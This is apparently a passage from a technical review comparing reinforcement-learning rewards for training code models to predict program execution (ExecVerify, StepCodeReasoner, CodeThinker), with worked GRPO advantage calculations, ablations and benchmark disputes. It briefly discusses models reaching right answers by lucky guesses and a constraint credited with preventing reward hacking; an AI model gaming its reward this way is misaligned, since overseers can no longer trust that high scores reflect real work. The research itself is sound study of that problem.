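For `f("a7b3")`, these rules produce 18 questions, 7 about data flow and 11 about control flow. One data-flow question is what value and type `total` has after line 5 first runs, and the answer is `7; int`. One control-flow question is which line runs immediately after the third run of line 4, when `c` is `"b"`. The answer is the text of line 3, `for c in s:`, which the model has to copy exactly.

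Input prediction has no such questions, because different valid inputs can lead to different runs, so its reward is still either 2 or 0.

### What a guess still earns

For output prediction, the reward combines the final answer with the questions:

$$R = 2\big((1-a)\,R_{\text{output}} + a\,R_{\text{questions}}\big)$$

$R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, $R_{\text{questions}}$ is the share of questions answered correctly, and $a$ sets the balance between them. Tang and colleagues use $a = 0.5$, which makes the reward simply the sum of the two. With ten questions, three possible rollouts would earn:

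| Output | Questions right | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 of 10 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |

A model that guesses the output correctly earns half the maximum reward even if it gets all ten questions about intermediate states wrong. It earns the same amount if it answers all ten correctly but gets the output wrong.

However, GRPO compares rewards within a group, so it will not necessarily reinforce the guess. If the three rollouts in the table formed a group, their advantages would be +1.30, −1.14 and −0.16, and training would slightly discourage the guess. With a final-answer reward, both rollouts with the right output would have an advantage of +0.71.

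The questions are less effective against a response with a single mistake. For example, one rollout adds 7 and 3 to get 8 but still correctly answers `True`. Of the 18 possible questions, only the one about `total` after line 5 runs for the second time exposes the error. A random selection of ten questions includes it 56% of the time, and even then the rollout earns 1.9 instead of 2.

Suppose the question is included and the group has eight rollouts. Three reason soundly and earn 2, the lucky one earns 1.9, and four get a sum of 9, answer `False` and earn 0.9. The lucky rollout then has an advantage of +0.86, compared with +1 under a final-answer reward, so training still makes `7 + 3 = 8` more probable, almost as strongly as it would with that reward.

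The result changes if all eight rollouts answer `True` and only one has made the mistake. A final-answer reward then gives no update, while a reward for answering the questions correctly gives the flawed rollout an advantage of −2.65. So questions about intermediate states help most with programs whose output the model already gets right. They can also provide an update when every rollout gets the output wrong, as long as some rollouts answer more questions correctly than others.

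In both situations, $a$ does not affect the advantages, because every rollout has the same output score and GRPO cancels the scale of the remaining differences. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found that $a$ had little effect on the results. Average accuracy over seven benchmark scores was 80.7% with $a = 0.25$, 80.8% with 0.5 and 80.6% with 0.75.

Qin and colleagues criticise the reward for scoring each question independently, so that a wrong answer about an early step does not affect the credit for later ones. The algorithm also assigns a single advantage to the whole response. A wrong intermediate answer lowers the total reward, but the update does not single out the sentence where the reasoning failed.

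### Results on predicting execution

To compare the rewards, Tang and colleagues drew 60,000 training examples from one pool. The two runs with a warm-up used 30,000 examples for the warm-up and 30,000 for reinforcement learning, while the run without a warm-up used all 60,000 for reinforcement learning. Each set contained equal numbers of output-prediction and input-prediction examples. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

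| Training | CRUXEval outputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | REval Output | CRUXEval inputs | REval Coverage | REval State | REval Path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.8 |
| Final-answer reward | 74.9 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 83.2 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 71.4 |
| Warm-up, then final-answer reward | 83.5 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 76.3 |
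| Warm-up, then reward with questions | 85.6 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning without a warm-up worked much better here than in CodeReasoner. It raised CRUXEval output prediction from 61.0% to 74.9%, compared with 65.5% in the earlier paper, and improved output prediction on REval instead of harming it. Both runs used the same model and kind of reward, but the later one had more than three times as many examples, which Tang and colleagues had filtered for difficulty. According to their reported settings, it also sampled about 512,000 rollouts, against roughly 188,000 for CodeReasoner. The weak result in CodeReasoner was therefore not a general limit of this training without a warm-up. The warm-up still added another 8.6 points, even though it left only half as many examples for reinforcement learning.

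Adding questions about intermediate states raised the average of the seven scores from 76.3% to 80.8%. Path rose by 21.6 points and State by 7.3, which together make up 92% of the total net gain of 31.3 points across the seven scores.

The questions in these two tests closely resemble the training questions, but the programs are different. Chen and colleagues took REval's code from the benchmarks HumanEval and ClassEval, whereas ExecVerify trains on synthetic functions. So the model learned to answer these kinds of questions about unfamiliar code.

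Tang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. It compares every pair of positions but skips any position paired with itself. The model trained on final answers overlooked that condition and reported that the function had stored the pair `(1.0, 1.0)`. The model trained with questions skipped the first pass, which pairs a position with itself, and gave the correct pair, `(1.0, 2.0)`. Because Tang and colleagues chose the example, it shows what kind of error training with questions can correct, but not how often it does.

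Output prediction improved much less, by 2.1 points on CRUXEval (about 17 of 800 problems), 1.3 on LiveCodeBench (about 6 of 479) and 0.9 on REval. On another 241 problems that involve external libraries, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.7%, or by about five problems. The increase on all four sets is some evidence of a real improvement, but each gain is small enough that it might not appear in another training run.

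The CodeReasoner model, which was trained with only a final-answer reward, predicts output as well as the model trained with questions about intermediate states. Both scored 85.6% on CRUXEval, and CodeReasoner averaged 83.6% over the three output tasks, compared with 83.7% for the other model. This comparison is less controlled because the training data differed, but when Qin and colleagues retrained both methods on shared data, the final-answer version scored slightly higher.

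The source of ExecVerify's final-answer baseline scores is also uncertain. The scores on LiveCodeBench, State and Path match CodeReasoner's to a tenth of a point, which is surprising if the two models trained on different data, and neither paper explains the match. If the scores came from the earlier CodeReasoner model, the comparison would involve a change of data as well as reward. The large gap on Path would probably remain if only the reward changed, though. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang and colleagues trained their own final-answer model, which scored 69.1% on State and 53.2% on Path, close to the baseline scores in ExecVerify.

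Input prediction accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.0%, a loss of about 26 of CRUXEval's 800 problems. Tang and colleagues do not discuss the drop. One possible cause is that half the training examples ask for inputs and have no extra questions. The rollouts for such an example are often all right or all wrong, which produces no update, whereas the rollouts for an example with ten questions almost always differ in reward. Adding questions may therefore have shifted the training towards output prediction, even though the number of examples of each task stayed the same. A run that gave more weight to input prediction could test this.

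### Do models learn mainly what is scored?

The gains were concentrated in State and Path, which suggests that the model mainly improved at the questions that earned it a reward. ExecVerify tests this directly by repeating the training with a reward for only one type of question. The prompts are unchanged, so the model still has to answer both types.

| Questions that earn reward | CRUXEval outputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | REval Output | CRUXEval inputs | REval Coverage | REval State | REval Path |
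|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 83.5 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 51.4 |
| Control flow | 84.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Data flow | 84.9 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 54.6 |
| Both | 85.6 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 |

Rewarding control-flow answers raised Path by 23.3 points over the final-answer run but State by only 1.6. Rewarding data-flow answers raised State by 8.5 points and Path by 3.2. In each case, the model also answered the other type of question throughout training but improved very little at it, evidently because those answers were not rewarded.

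Compared with the final-answer run, rewarding one type alone lowered neither the State score nor the Path score. Tang and colleagues write that rewarding one type alone hurts performance on the other, which is true only in comparison with the run that rewarded both.

Coverage is a useful further test because the model must predict whether a given line runs, and the training did not include that type of question. A model that had become generally better at following control flow should also answer it more accurately. Yet rewarding control-flow questions raised the Coverage score by only 1.6 points, to 86.0%. There was room for a larger gain, since the 14-billion-parameter version of CodeReasoner reached 93.7% with a final-answer reward.

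The control-flow reward raised the score on Path by 23.3 points, but raised the average for output prediction over the three benchmarks by only 0.2. Data-flow questions raised that average by 0.8 points, and using both types of question raised it by 1.4.

A model can become much better at naming the next line to run without predicting outputs better, even though a program's output depends on the order in which its lines run. One explanation is that a model can work out `f("a7b3")` by picking out the digits and adding them, without naming any lines.

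The Path questions also partly test a convention, which is how the interpreter records loops. After line 5 adds 7 to `total`, Python returns to line 3 to fetch the next character, and only then runs the check on line 4. A model that answers "line 4" follows the program's logic correctly but gets the question wrong. Some of the gain on Path may therefore come from learning this convention.

Earlier results fit this explanation. When Chen and colleagues introduced REval, StarCoder2-7B predicted 63.9% of outputs correctly but only 5.0% of next statements. Showing worked reasoning in the prompt raised CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's accuracy on next statements from 10.8% to 21.4%, while its accuracy on outputs fell from 62.6% to 55.8%. Performance on Path evidently depends a good deal on how well the model understands what answer is expected. But convention is unlikely to explain every error, because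 the example of the two closest numbers involved a real mistake about whether a line would run.

Models can also improve at tasks that are not scored. In ExecVerify's run without a warm-up, a final-answer reward alone raised State from 51.7% to 65.1%, although the training included no questions about variables' values. This makes sense because a model usually has to work out those values to predict the output. The evidence suggests that training improves the rewarded answers and the skills the model uses to reach them, but improves other related skills much less.

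Two later experiments that reward variable values leave even this claim uncertain. Qin and colleagues' training raised State from 42.0% to 46.3% but lowered Path from 47.2% to 44.5%, as one would expect if the reward helped mainly with values. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, replacing a final-answer reward with rewards for intermediate values raised State by 13.2 points and Path by 9.9, even though no reward depended on naming the next line.

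## Training runs that reward each step or stop paying after an error

ExecVerify's reward does not single out mistakes, and it still gives credit for the steps after them. Two other methods from 2026 try to fix this. StepCodeReasoner computes a separate advantage for each step, while CodeThinker gives no reward for any step after the first error. Both use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as their main model.

### Print statements as checkpoints

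StepCodeReasoner, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML, changes the program before the model sees it. GPT-4o inserts print statements after important assignments, after each loop and just before the function returns. Its instructions forbid prints inside loops, because they would make the trace too long. Under these rules, `f` becomes:

```python
def f(s):
    total = 0
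    print(f'total: {total}')
    for c in s:
        if c.isdigit():
            total += int(c)
    print(f'total: {total}')
    res = total % 2 == 0
    print(f'return_val: {res}')
    return res
```

On `"a7b3"`, this prints `total: 0`, `total: 10` and `return_val: True`. The model reads the longer program and, for each print statement in order, reasons in words and then predicts the printed line. It then gives its final answer. A script can check every prediction against the program's actual output. Wang and colleagues also tried using language models to judge the steps, but even GPT-4o judged only 72.6% of them correctly.

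Input prediction has checkpoints too, unlike in ExecVerify. The model first commits to an input and then predicts what the program prints on it.

Wang and colleagues call their training algorithm Bi-Level GRPO in the paper and Dual-Granularity GRPO in the conference abstract. Let $r_i$ be 1 if a rollout predicts checkpoint $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. The advantage for that checkpoint is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)} + 0.3\, r_i\,(1 + m_i)$$

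The mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts' predictions at the same checkpoint, so the first part is the usual GRPO comparison applied to one step at a time. The second part is a bonus for correct predictions. $m_i$ is the share of the same rollout's predictions at later checkpoints that are also correct, and is 0 at the last checkpoint.

In the earlier rollout that adds 7 and 3 to get 8 but still answers `True`, the three predictions are right, wrong and right. The first gets a bonus of 1.5 because one of the two later predictions is right. The second gets 0 and the third gets 1. Multiplying these by 0.3 gives 0.45, 0 and 0.3.

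Now put this rollout in the same group of eight as before, with three rollouts that reason soundly and four that get a sum of 9 and answer `False`. The advantages at each checkpoint are:

| Rollout | First `total` | Second `total` | `return_val` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 10, `True` | +0.60 | +1.89 | +1.30 |
| Sum of 8, `True` | +0.45 | −0.77 | +1.30 |
| Sum of 9, `False` | +0.30 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

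The wrong line `total: 8` has a negative advantage, while the correct line before it has a positive one. ExecVerify's reward would give every token in this rollout the same advantage, +0.86.

However, the objective also has a term for the final answer, with an ordinary GRPO advantage that applies to the entire response. This advantage is +1 for the lucky rollout. If the training code follows the published formulas, the tokens of `total: 8` receive −0.77 + 1 = +0.23. Training would then still make the error slightly more probable, though much less so than with a final-answer reward alone. It is unclear from the formulas whether a checkpoint's advantage applies to the reasoning before the predicted line or only to the line itself.

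Unusually, the bonus stays positive when every rollout is right. The comparison part is then zero, as in ordinary GRPO, but the three checkpoints still receive +0.6, +0.6 and +0.3. If the model always succeeds on a program, these updates cancel out on average, because they boost each response in proportion to how often the model writes it, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a group of five, the size Wang and colleagues used, the updates may still push the model towards whichever wording it happened to sample. The bonus is more useful when the model succeeds most of the time but not always, since under ordinary GRPO the model learns nothing from all-correct groups.

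The size of the bonus is uncertain. The paper's formula gives 1 for each correct checkpoint, but its settings divide a total of 1 among all checkpoints, and its worked examples give 0.16 for each of six. At that smaller scale, the bonus would never exceed about 0.06.

### Results with the checkpoints

Wang and colleagues reused CodeReasoner's training programs but took the warm-up explanations from GPT-4o instead of QwQ-32B. Their ablation gives these scores, in percent:

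| Training | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | LiveCodeBench inputs | REval Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 77.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Step rewards only | 82.0 | 80.5 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Warm-up, then final-answer reward | 88.0 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Warm-up, then step rewards | 91.6 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 84.5 | 91.8 |

Reinforcement learning with either reward accounts for most of the improvement over the warm-up. Replacing the final-answer reward with step rewards adds 3.6 points on CRUXEval outputs, or about 29 of 800 problems, and 3.9 points on LiveCodeBench outputs, or about 19 of 479. These gains are larger than ExecVerify's. Input prediction also improves, by 4.0 points on CRUXEval and 3.5 on LiveCodeBench. In contrast, it fell by 3.3 points on CRUXEval when Tang and colleagues added questions about intermediate states.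 Having checkpoints for both input and output prediction may explain the difference.

The gain is 3.6 points if the final-answer model scored 88.0% on CRUXEval outputs, as one of the paper's tables reports, but 7.1 points if it scored 84.5%, as a second table reports. The 84.5% may be a copying error, since it is also that model's LiveCodeBench score, so the smaller gain is the safer figure.

It is unclear whether the bonus helps, because Wang and colleagues did not report benchmark scores for step rewards without it. In their training runs, reward rose highest with the bonus and stalled earliest with a final-answer reward, but a higher training reward doesn't necessarily mean better predictions on new programs.

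### The test without inserted prints

In these tests, a language model had also added print statements to the benchmark programs, and its instructions allowed it to split a complicated line into simpler ones where a print required it. StepCodeReasoner's 91.6% and CodeReasoner's 85.6% on CRUXEval outputs therefore come from different versions of the same problems. To find out how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues also tested their model on the original programs. Each score below is an average across output and input prediction.

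| Model | Test programs | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner | Original | 86.0 | 77.7 |
| StepCodeReasoner | Original | 84.8 | 77.0 |
| StepCodeReasoner | With inserted prints | 91.1 | 86.5 |

Without the prints, StepCodeReasoner loses its lead and scores slightly below CodeReasoner. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the model has internalised execution reasoning as a general ability. Training did improve its results without prints a lot, since Tang and colleagues measured the untrained model at an average of only 63.5% on CRUXEval. But CodeReasoner, trained on the same programs with a final-answer reward, improved at least as much. This test therefore gives no evidence that rewarding each step taught the model to follow execution any better on ordinary programs.

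The test may understate what the model learned, because the model was trained to predict printed lines and an unfamiliar format can lower a score by itself. The prompt also asked for the answer directly, without a trace. The paper does not say whether the model could still reason in words before answering. If it could not, 84.8% would be remarkable, because CodeReasoner scored only 53.8% on CRUXEval outputs when it had to answer immediately.

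Inserted prints may help a model even without step rewards, because they mark where it should write down a value that its later reasoning can refer back to. The final-answer model in the ablation scored 88.0% on CRUXEval outputs, apparently with prints. CodeReasoner, trained on the same programs with the same kind of reward, scored 85.6% without them. This suggests that about 2.4 points of StepCodeReasoner's 6-point lead came from the prints and the different warm-up, and about 3.6 from the step rewards. Testing the final-answer model without prints would separate these effects better.

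Software can insert the prints before the model reads a program, so relying on them is not a serious obstacle in practice. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-9B, chose the same print positions as GPT-4o for 84.2% of programs. Responses are longer, averaging about 470 tokens on CRUXEval outputs, compared with 310 for CodeReasoner.

### Credit that stops at the first error

CodeThinker, Qin and colleagues' method, leaves the program unchanged and has the model divide it into blocks. An outermost loop and everything inside it form one block. For each block, the model copies the code, reasons about it in words and lists the current values of all the variables. The reward is zero if any part of the response breaks the required format or divides the program in the wrong places.

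Each block has a weight based on its cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure that starts at 1 and adds 1 for every branch or loop. CodeThinker also treats the `def` line as a block, but leaving it out makes the arithmetic simpler. `f` then has three blocks:

| Block | Weight | Correct values after it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | 1 | `total` is 0 |
| The loop and the `if` inside it | 3 | `total` is 10, `c` is `"3"` |
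| The return line | 1 | unchanged |

The process reward has a maximum of 2:

$$R_{\text{process}} = 2 \times \frac{\text{weight of the blocks before the first error}}{\text{weight of all blocks}}$$

A rollout that gets a sum of 8 makes its first error in the second block, so its reward is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The third block adds nothing to the reward, whatever the model writes there.

The answer reward, also worth up to 2, is gated, so a correct answer earns it only if the process reward is at its maximum. The lucky `True` therefore earns none of it, and the rollout's total is 0.4 out of a possible 4, the same as for a rollout that gets a sum of 9 and answers `False`. In the group of eight, the three sound rollouts have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five have −0.77. CodeThinker therefore discourages the lucky rollout as strongly as the ones with wrong answers, while the final-answer reward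 and ExecVerify's reward both reinforce it.

However, CodeThinker's update is less precise than StepCodeReasoner's because it combines the block scores into one number, as ExecVerify does with its question scores. The lucky rollout's correct first block therefore receives the same −0.77 as the mistake.

Neither method checks what happens inside a loop. If a model skips one digit, counts another twice and arrives at 10 by accident, both accept the result. ExecVerify's questions can catch this error because they cover individual passes through the loop.

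The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes a gate that works in the opposite direction. Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method, rewards good reasoning only when the resulting program is correct. This suits code generation because a model judges the reasoning and may be mistaken, while running the program gives firmer evidence. The reverse suits output prediction, where an interpreter can check the intermediate values exactly but a correct answer may be a guess.

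### Concentrating the sampling on correct beginnings

A strict reward is of little use if no rollout gets far enough to earn it. CodeThinker therefore samples four of its eight rollouts in the ordinary way and produces the other four by dynamic beam sampling.

1. The model starts four responses and writes the first block of each.
2. A script compares the variable values with the real ones and updates each response's score.
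3. The responses with the highest score continue, and copies of them replace the rest. If two responses tie for first place, each continues as two copies.
4. The model writes the next block of each response, and the procedure repeats until the responses are complete.

Suppose a program has three blocks and the model gets each one right half the time. An ordinary rollout gets all three right 12.5% of the time, so 34% of groups of eight would contain no fully correct rollout. With beam sampling, only one of four responses has to be correct at each block, which happens 94% of the time. All four responses then end with three correct blocks 82% of the time, and the share of groups with no fully correct rollout falls to about 10%.

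Many groups then contain four correct rollouts and four ordinary ones that are mostly wrong, which gives GRPO a clear difference to learn from. Qin and colleagues observed a higher average reward and a larger spread of rewards during training. They found an even split between ordinary and beam sampling worked best.

However, the four copies share their opening blocks and the checker helped choose them, so they are not independent attempts. The group's average reward therefore no longer measures how well the model does alone. An ordinary rollout that succeeds without this help also gets a smaller advantage, because the selected responses raise the average it is compared with.

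### What each part of CodeThinker contributes

Qin and colleagues removed parts of the method and retrained the model. The figures are accuracy in percent, and the average also includes function-level output prediction on REval. The four middle versions each lack beam sampling and one other part.

| Version | CRUXEval outputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.88 | 86.30 | 82.57 |
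| No beam sampling | 76.25 | 85.18 | 81.48 |
| Also no consistency constraint | 75.95 | 84.89 | 81.26 |
| Also no answer reward | 75.80 | 84.34 | 81.07 |
| Also no complexity weights | 74.50 | 84.80 | 80.75 |
| Also no process reward | 74.93 | 84.59 | 80.56 |
| No reinforcement learning | 71.30 | 72.28 | 72.68 |

Removing reinforcement learning lowered the score by 9.89 points, far more than any change to the reward did. Removing beam sampling lowered it by 1.09 points. Keeping beam sampling but increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 raised the score by 1.02 points, so beam sampling helps about as much as quadrupling the rollouts.

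Without beam sampling, dropping the process reward lowers the average by a further 0.92 points. Most of this benefit seems to depend on how the blocks are weighted, since a process reward that counts all blocks equally averages 80.75%, only 0.19 points better than no process reward. One likely reason is that equal weights reward `total = 0` as much as the loop, so a model can earn much of the reward from blocks it already gets right. Easy unit tests caused a similar problem in code generation.

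The consistency constraint, which Qin and colleagues credit with preventing reward hacking, adds only 0.22 points. They do not specify whether the constraint is the gate on the answer, the rule that credit stops at the first error, or both. The stopping rule should rarely matter, because the model has to list every variable after every block, so a wrong value usually stays wrong until the end. In the example, `total` is still 8 in the third block, so that block would fail even if the script scored it separately. The rule makes a difference only when the program later overwrites the wrong value or the model silently corrects it.

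The gate changes rewards more often, because a wrong intermediate value can still lead to a right answer. Its effect on accuracy may instead be small because training already favours sound reasoning without it, since a fully correct rollout gets a higher reward than one that reaches the right answer despite an error. A model can also reason more soundly without predicting more outputs correctly, and the share of blocks that CodeThinker completed before its first error rose steeply during training.

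Differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret here. Qin and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and report the averages, but they give no measure of the variation and don't say whether they repeated the training or only the testing.

The ablation also helps explain CodeThinker's lead of 3.37 points over the version of CodeReasoner that Qin and colleagues trained. Without the process reward and beam sampling, CodeThinker is close to CodeReasoner with a different response format, but it still leads by 1.36 points. The process reward then adds 0.92 points and beam sampling adds 1.09. So the response format, in which the model writes out the variables block by block, may help more than the process reward.

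### Why the reported scores disagree

CodeThinker scores 76.88% on CRUXEval outputs, below the 85.6% that Tang and colleagues report for ExecVerify. Qin and colleagues still present CodeThinker as the better method because ExecVerify reached only 71.88% when they trained it themselves.

| Method | CRUXEval outputs, original paper | CRUXEval outputs, rerun | LiveCodeBench outputs, original paper | LiveCodeBench outputs, rerun |
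|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner | 85.6 | 73.45 | 81.0 | 84.59 |
| ExecVerify | 85.6 | 71.88 | 82.3 | 82.00 |

For the rerun, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each method's rewards on their own 9,142 examples from 651 LeetCode solutions. They did not test the models that Tang and colleagues released. ExecVerify's original 60,000 examples were synthetic functions, nearly half of them about strings.

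This difference probably explains why the scores fell on one benchmark and not on the other. ExecVerify's synthetic functions resemble CRUXEval's, since both focus on Python's built-in methods. The rerun's data and LiveCodeBench's execution problems both come from LeetCode. A general fault in the rerun would have lowered both scores. Both groups checked their training programs for close matches with the benchmarks, so the likely cause is a similar style of program rather than copied problems.

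The rerun was also shorter, with about 110,000 rollouts according to its settings, compared with 512,000 in the original ExecVerify run. Tang and colleagues updated all of the model's weights during the warm-up, while Qin and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

The questions may also have differed. Tang and colleagues say they generated questions only from lines that ran. But in the sample Qin and colleagues print from their rerun, three of the five questions ask what follows a line that never ran, or that ran fewer times than the question assumes, and the correct answer is −1. Qin and colleagues say they used the released software, so that software may not match the published description.

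Other results also suggest that the rerun did not suit ExecVerify. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 32.0% after ExecVerify training, below the 36.9% that the untrained model scored with one worked example in the prompt. Llama3-8B averaged 33.7%, compared with 35.6% for the untrained model prompted the same way. Other groups have not reported such a decline, and Tang and colleagues found that ExecVerify improved Llama3-8B in their setup.

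Even the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has several different scores:

| Source and prompt | CRUXEval outputs | LiveCodeBench outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| Qin and colleagues, block format, no example | 60.95 | 58.08 |
| Qin and colleagues, block format, one example | 67.03 | 63.38 |
| Qin and colleagues, ordinary reasoning, one example | 68.70 | 67.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | 75.2 | not given |

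In Qin and colleagues' tests, changing only the prompt shifts the score by almost 8 points on CRUXEval and 10 on LiveCodeBench. The 75.2% from Wang and colleagues is probably a mistake, because their main table gives the same score to the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

The measured gain from training therefore depends on how the untrained model is prompted. On CRUXEval output prediction, CodeThinker scores 15.9 points higher than the untrained model prompted in the same format without an example, but only 8.2 points higher than the untrained model with its best prompt. Part of the 15.9-point gain comes from learning the format. The gain is also smaller on the Python part of CRUXEval-X, a multilingual version of the benchmark, where the score rises from 51.75% to 53.50%. Qin and colleagues do not explain the smaller gain, but a different prompt is one possible cause.

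### Which comparisons hold

The most reliable comparisons are within a single paper, where the base model, programs and test stay the same and only the reward changes. Each of the three papers includes such a comparison, and in all of them rewarding intermediate steps improves output prediction.

| Method | CRUXEval, without and with step rewards | Gain | LiveCodeBench, without and with step rewards | Gain |
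|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecVerify | 83.5, 85.6 | 2.1 | 81.0, 82.3 | 1.3 |
| StepCodeReasoner | 88.0, 91.6 | 3.6 | 84.5, 88.4 | 3.9 |
| CodeThinker, no beam sampling | 74.93, 76.25 | 1.3 | 84.59, 85.18 | 0.6 |

None of these comparisons is perfect. ExecVerify's baseline may come from the earlier CodeReasoner model, and StepCodeReasoner's gain comes from programs with inserted print statements. But three different designs all produced a gain, which is stronger evidence of a small real benefit than any one result would be.

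The scores do not show which of the three rewards is best. StepCodeReasoner's 91.6% and CodeThinker's 76.88% come from runs with different training data, warm-ups and test programs, and no published experiment trains both methods on the same data. The rerun compares CodeThinker with CodeReasoner and ExecVerify on shared data, but it gives little evidence of how those last two methods perform on the data their developers designed for them.

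CodeThinker's lead in that rerun also depends on the base model. It beats the retrained CodeReasoner by about 6 points on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Llama3-8B, but by only 0.4 points on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. On the 14-billion-parameter model, CodeReasoner's final-answer reward does better on LiveCodeBench, with 94.1% against 92.4%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement, so harder programs would better test whether larger models benefit from step rewards.

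## Inspecting trained models: right answers, wrong steps and where simulation breaks

Rewarding intermediate steps improved output prediction by only a few points. These rewards may still change how a model reaches its answers, so several researchers have scored the steps of trained models as well as their final outputs.

### How many intermediate values are right

Wang and colleagues gave five models the CRUXEval programs with print statements inserted. They scored each model on its final answers and on the share of printed lines it predicted exactly. The programs average 3.2 of these checkpoints. Both scores are percentages.

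| Model | Intermediate values right | Final answers right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 51.2 | 75.2 | 24.0 |
| CodeI/O | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| CodeReasoner | 63.5 | 85.6 | 22.1 |
| Warm-up, then final-answer reward | 66.3 | 84.5 | 18.2 |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7 | 91.6 | 10.9 |

These averages set a minimum for how often a right answer follows a wrong step, though they do not show the rate directly. CodeReasoner got 36.5% of the values wrong. Suppose every program has the same number of checkpoints, and CodeReasoner got every value wrong in the 14.4% of programs it answered incorrectly. The remaining 22.1 points of error must then come from programs it answered correctly, so at least 26% of the values in those programs were wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of 12% for StepCodeReasoner.

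A right answer can follow a wrong value for several reasons. The program may reduce the value to something simpler, as when `f` turns a wrong sum into `True`, which happens to be correct, or it may never use the value again. The model may also correct itself in the reasoning before its final answer. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a response gets three of six printed lines wrong, including the line for the return value, and then gives the right answer with nothing in its reasoning to show where the correct string came from.

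Some of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The last print normally shows the return value, which is also the answer. If CodeReasoner got that line right as often as the answer, it got only about 53% of the earlier values right. That is surprisingly low for a model that got 85.6% of the answers right, because most answers depend on those values. Quotation marks may be one cause. Python prints a string without them, so a model that writes `res: 'abc'` instead of `res: abc` has the right value but fails an exact match.

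This affects the comparison between models, because CodeReasoner had never been trained to predict printed lines. The fourth model in the table is a fairer comparison for StepCodeReasoner, since its warm-up included them. It scored 66.3%, only 2.8 points above CodeReasoner, so unfamiliarity with the format probably explains little of StepCodeReasoner's lead. Step rewards raised StepCodeReasoner's share of correct values 14.4 points above the fourth model's. Some of that gap may still reflect formatting, because a final-answer reward does not penalise inexact printed lines.

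Wang and colleagues take the gap between CodeReasoner's two scores as confirmation that correct answers can hide flawed reasoning. The table does not show that rewarding final answers caused the flaws. CodeReasoner scored 12.3 points higher than the untrained model on intermediate values, and the gap between its two scores was slightly smaller than the untrained model's. But the comparison of gaps relies on the untrained model's doubtful 75.2%. With the 61.0% that Tang and colleagues measured, the untrained model's gap would be only 9.8 points, and training would have widened it.

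Language models can also score reasoning, without requiring a special format. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) used them this way for four coding tasks, including output prediction, and likewise treated sound reasoning as separate from a correct answer.

### Blocks completed before the first error

Qin and colleagues scored each response by the share of a program's blocks that the model completes correctly before its first mistake. Training with CodeThinker raised this score from 14.62% to 55.08% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

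This score is stricter than the one based on print statements. Counting the `def` line, `f` has four blocks. A response that gets a sum of 8 completes two of them before its error and scores 50%, even if it then answers `True`. With print statements, the same response gets two of three lines right and scores 67%. So CodeThinker's 55.08% doesn't mean that its steps are less accurate than StepCodeReasoner's.

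The untrained model's score of 14.62% is probably so low because many of its responses failed on format. The first block only requires the model to copy the program's arguments, which would earn 25% on a program with four blocks. In the same format, the untrained model also answered 62% of the benchmark problems correctly without an example, and 66% with one. CodeThinker's training check rejects a response if a tag shares a line with other text, a line number is missing or the copied code differs from the source. Qin and colleagues do not say whether they applied this check when they calculated the score. If they did, part of the increase comes from learning the format. The model's score after the warm-up would be a better baseline, because by then it had learned the format but had not yet received any reward.

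Even after training, the model completed only 55% of the blocks before making an error, though it answered 83% of the problems correctly. One reason may be that it has to list every variable, including those the program no longer needs. For example, after the loop in `f`, the model has to report that `c` is `"3"`, and a wrong value ends the count of completed blocks even though no later line uses `c`.

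### How Meta trained a model on execution traces

Code World Model (CWM), released by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team in September 2025, is a 32-billion-parameter model that can write out a program's execution line by line. According to *CWM* (2025), it first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. A second stage, called mid-training, added 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which came from execution traces and recordings of software agents at work.

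The traces came from several sources:

- More than 120 million Python functions, with inputs that the team generated by random testing and by prompting a language model.
- About 70,000 runs of solutions to programming contest problems.
- Unit tests from more than 21,000 runnable copies of software repositories.
- About 75 million traces that another model had rewritten as ordinary prose. The team discarded any rewrite that ended with the wrong output.

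The roughly 3 million agent recordings show a language model trying to fix bugs by editing files and running commands. The team also kept failed attempts so that CWM would learn how a computer responds to actions, whether or not they help.

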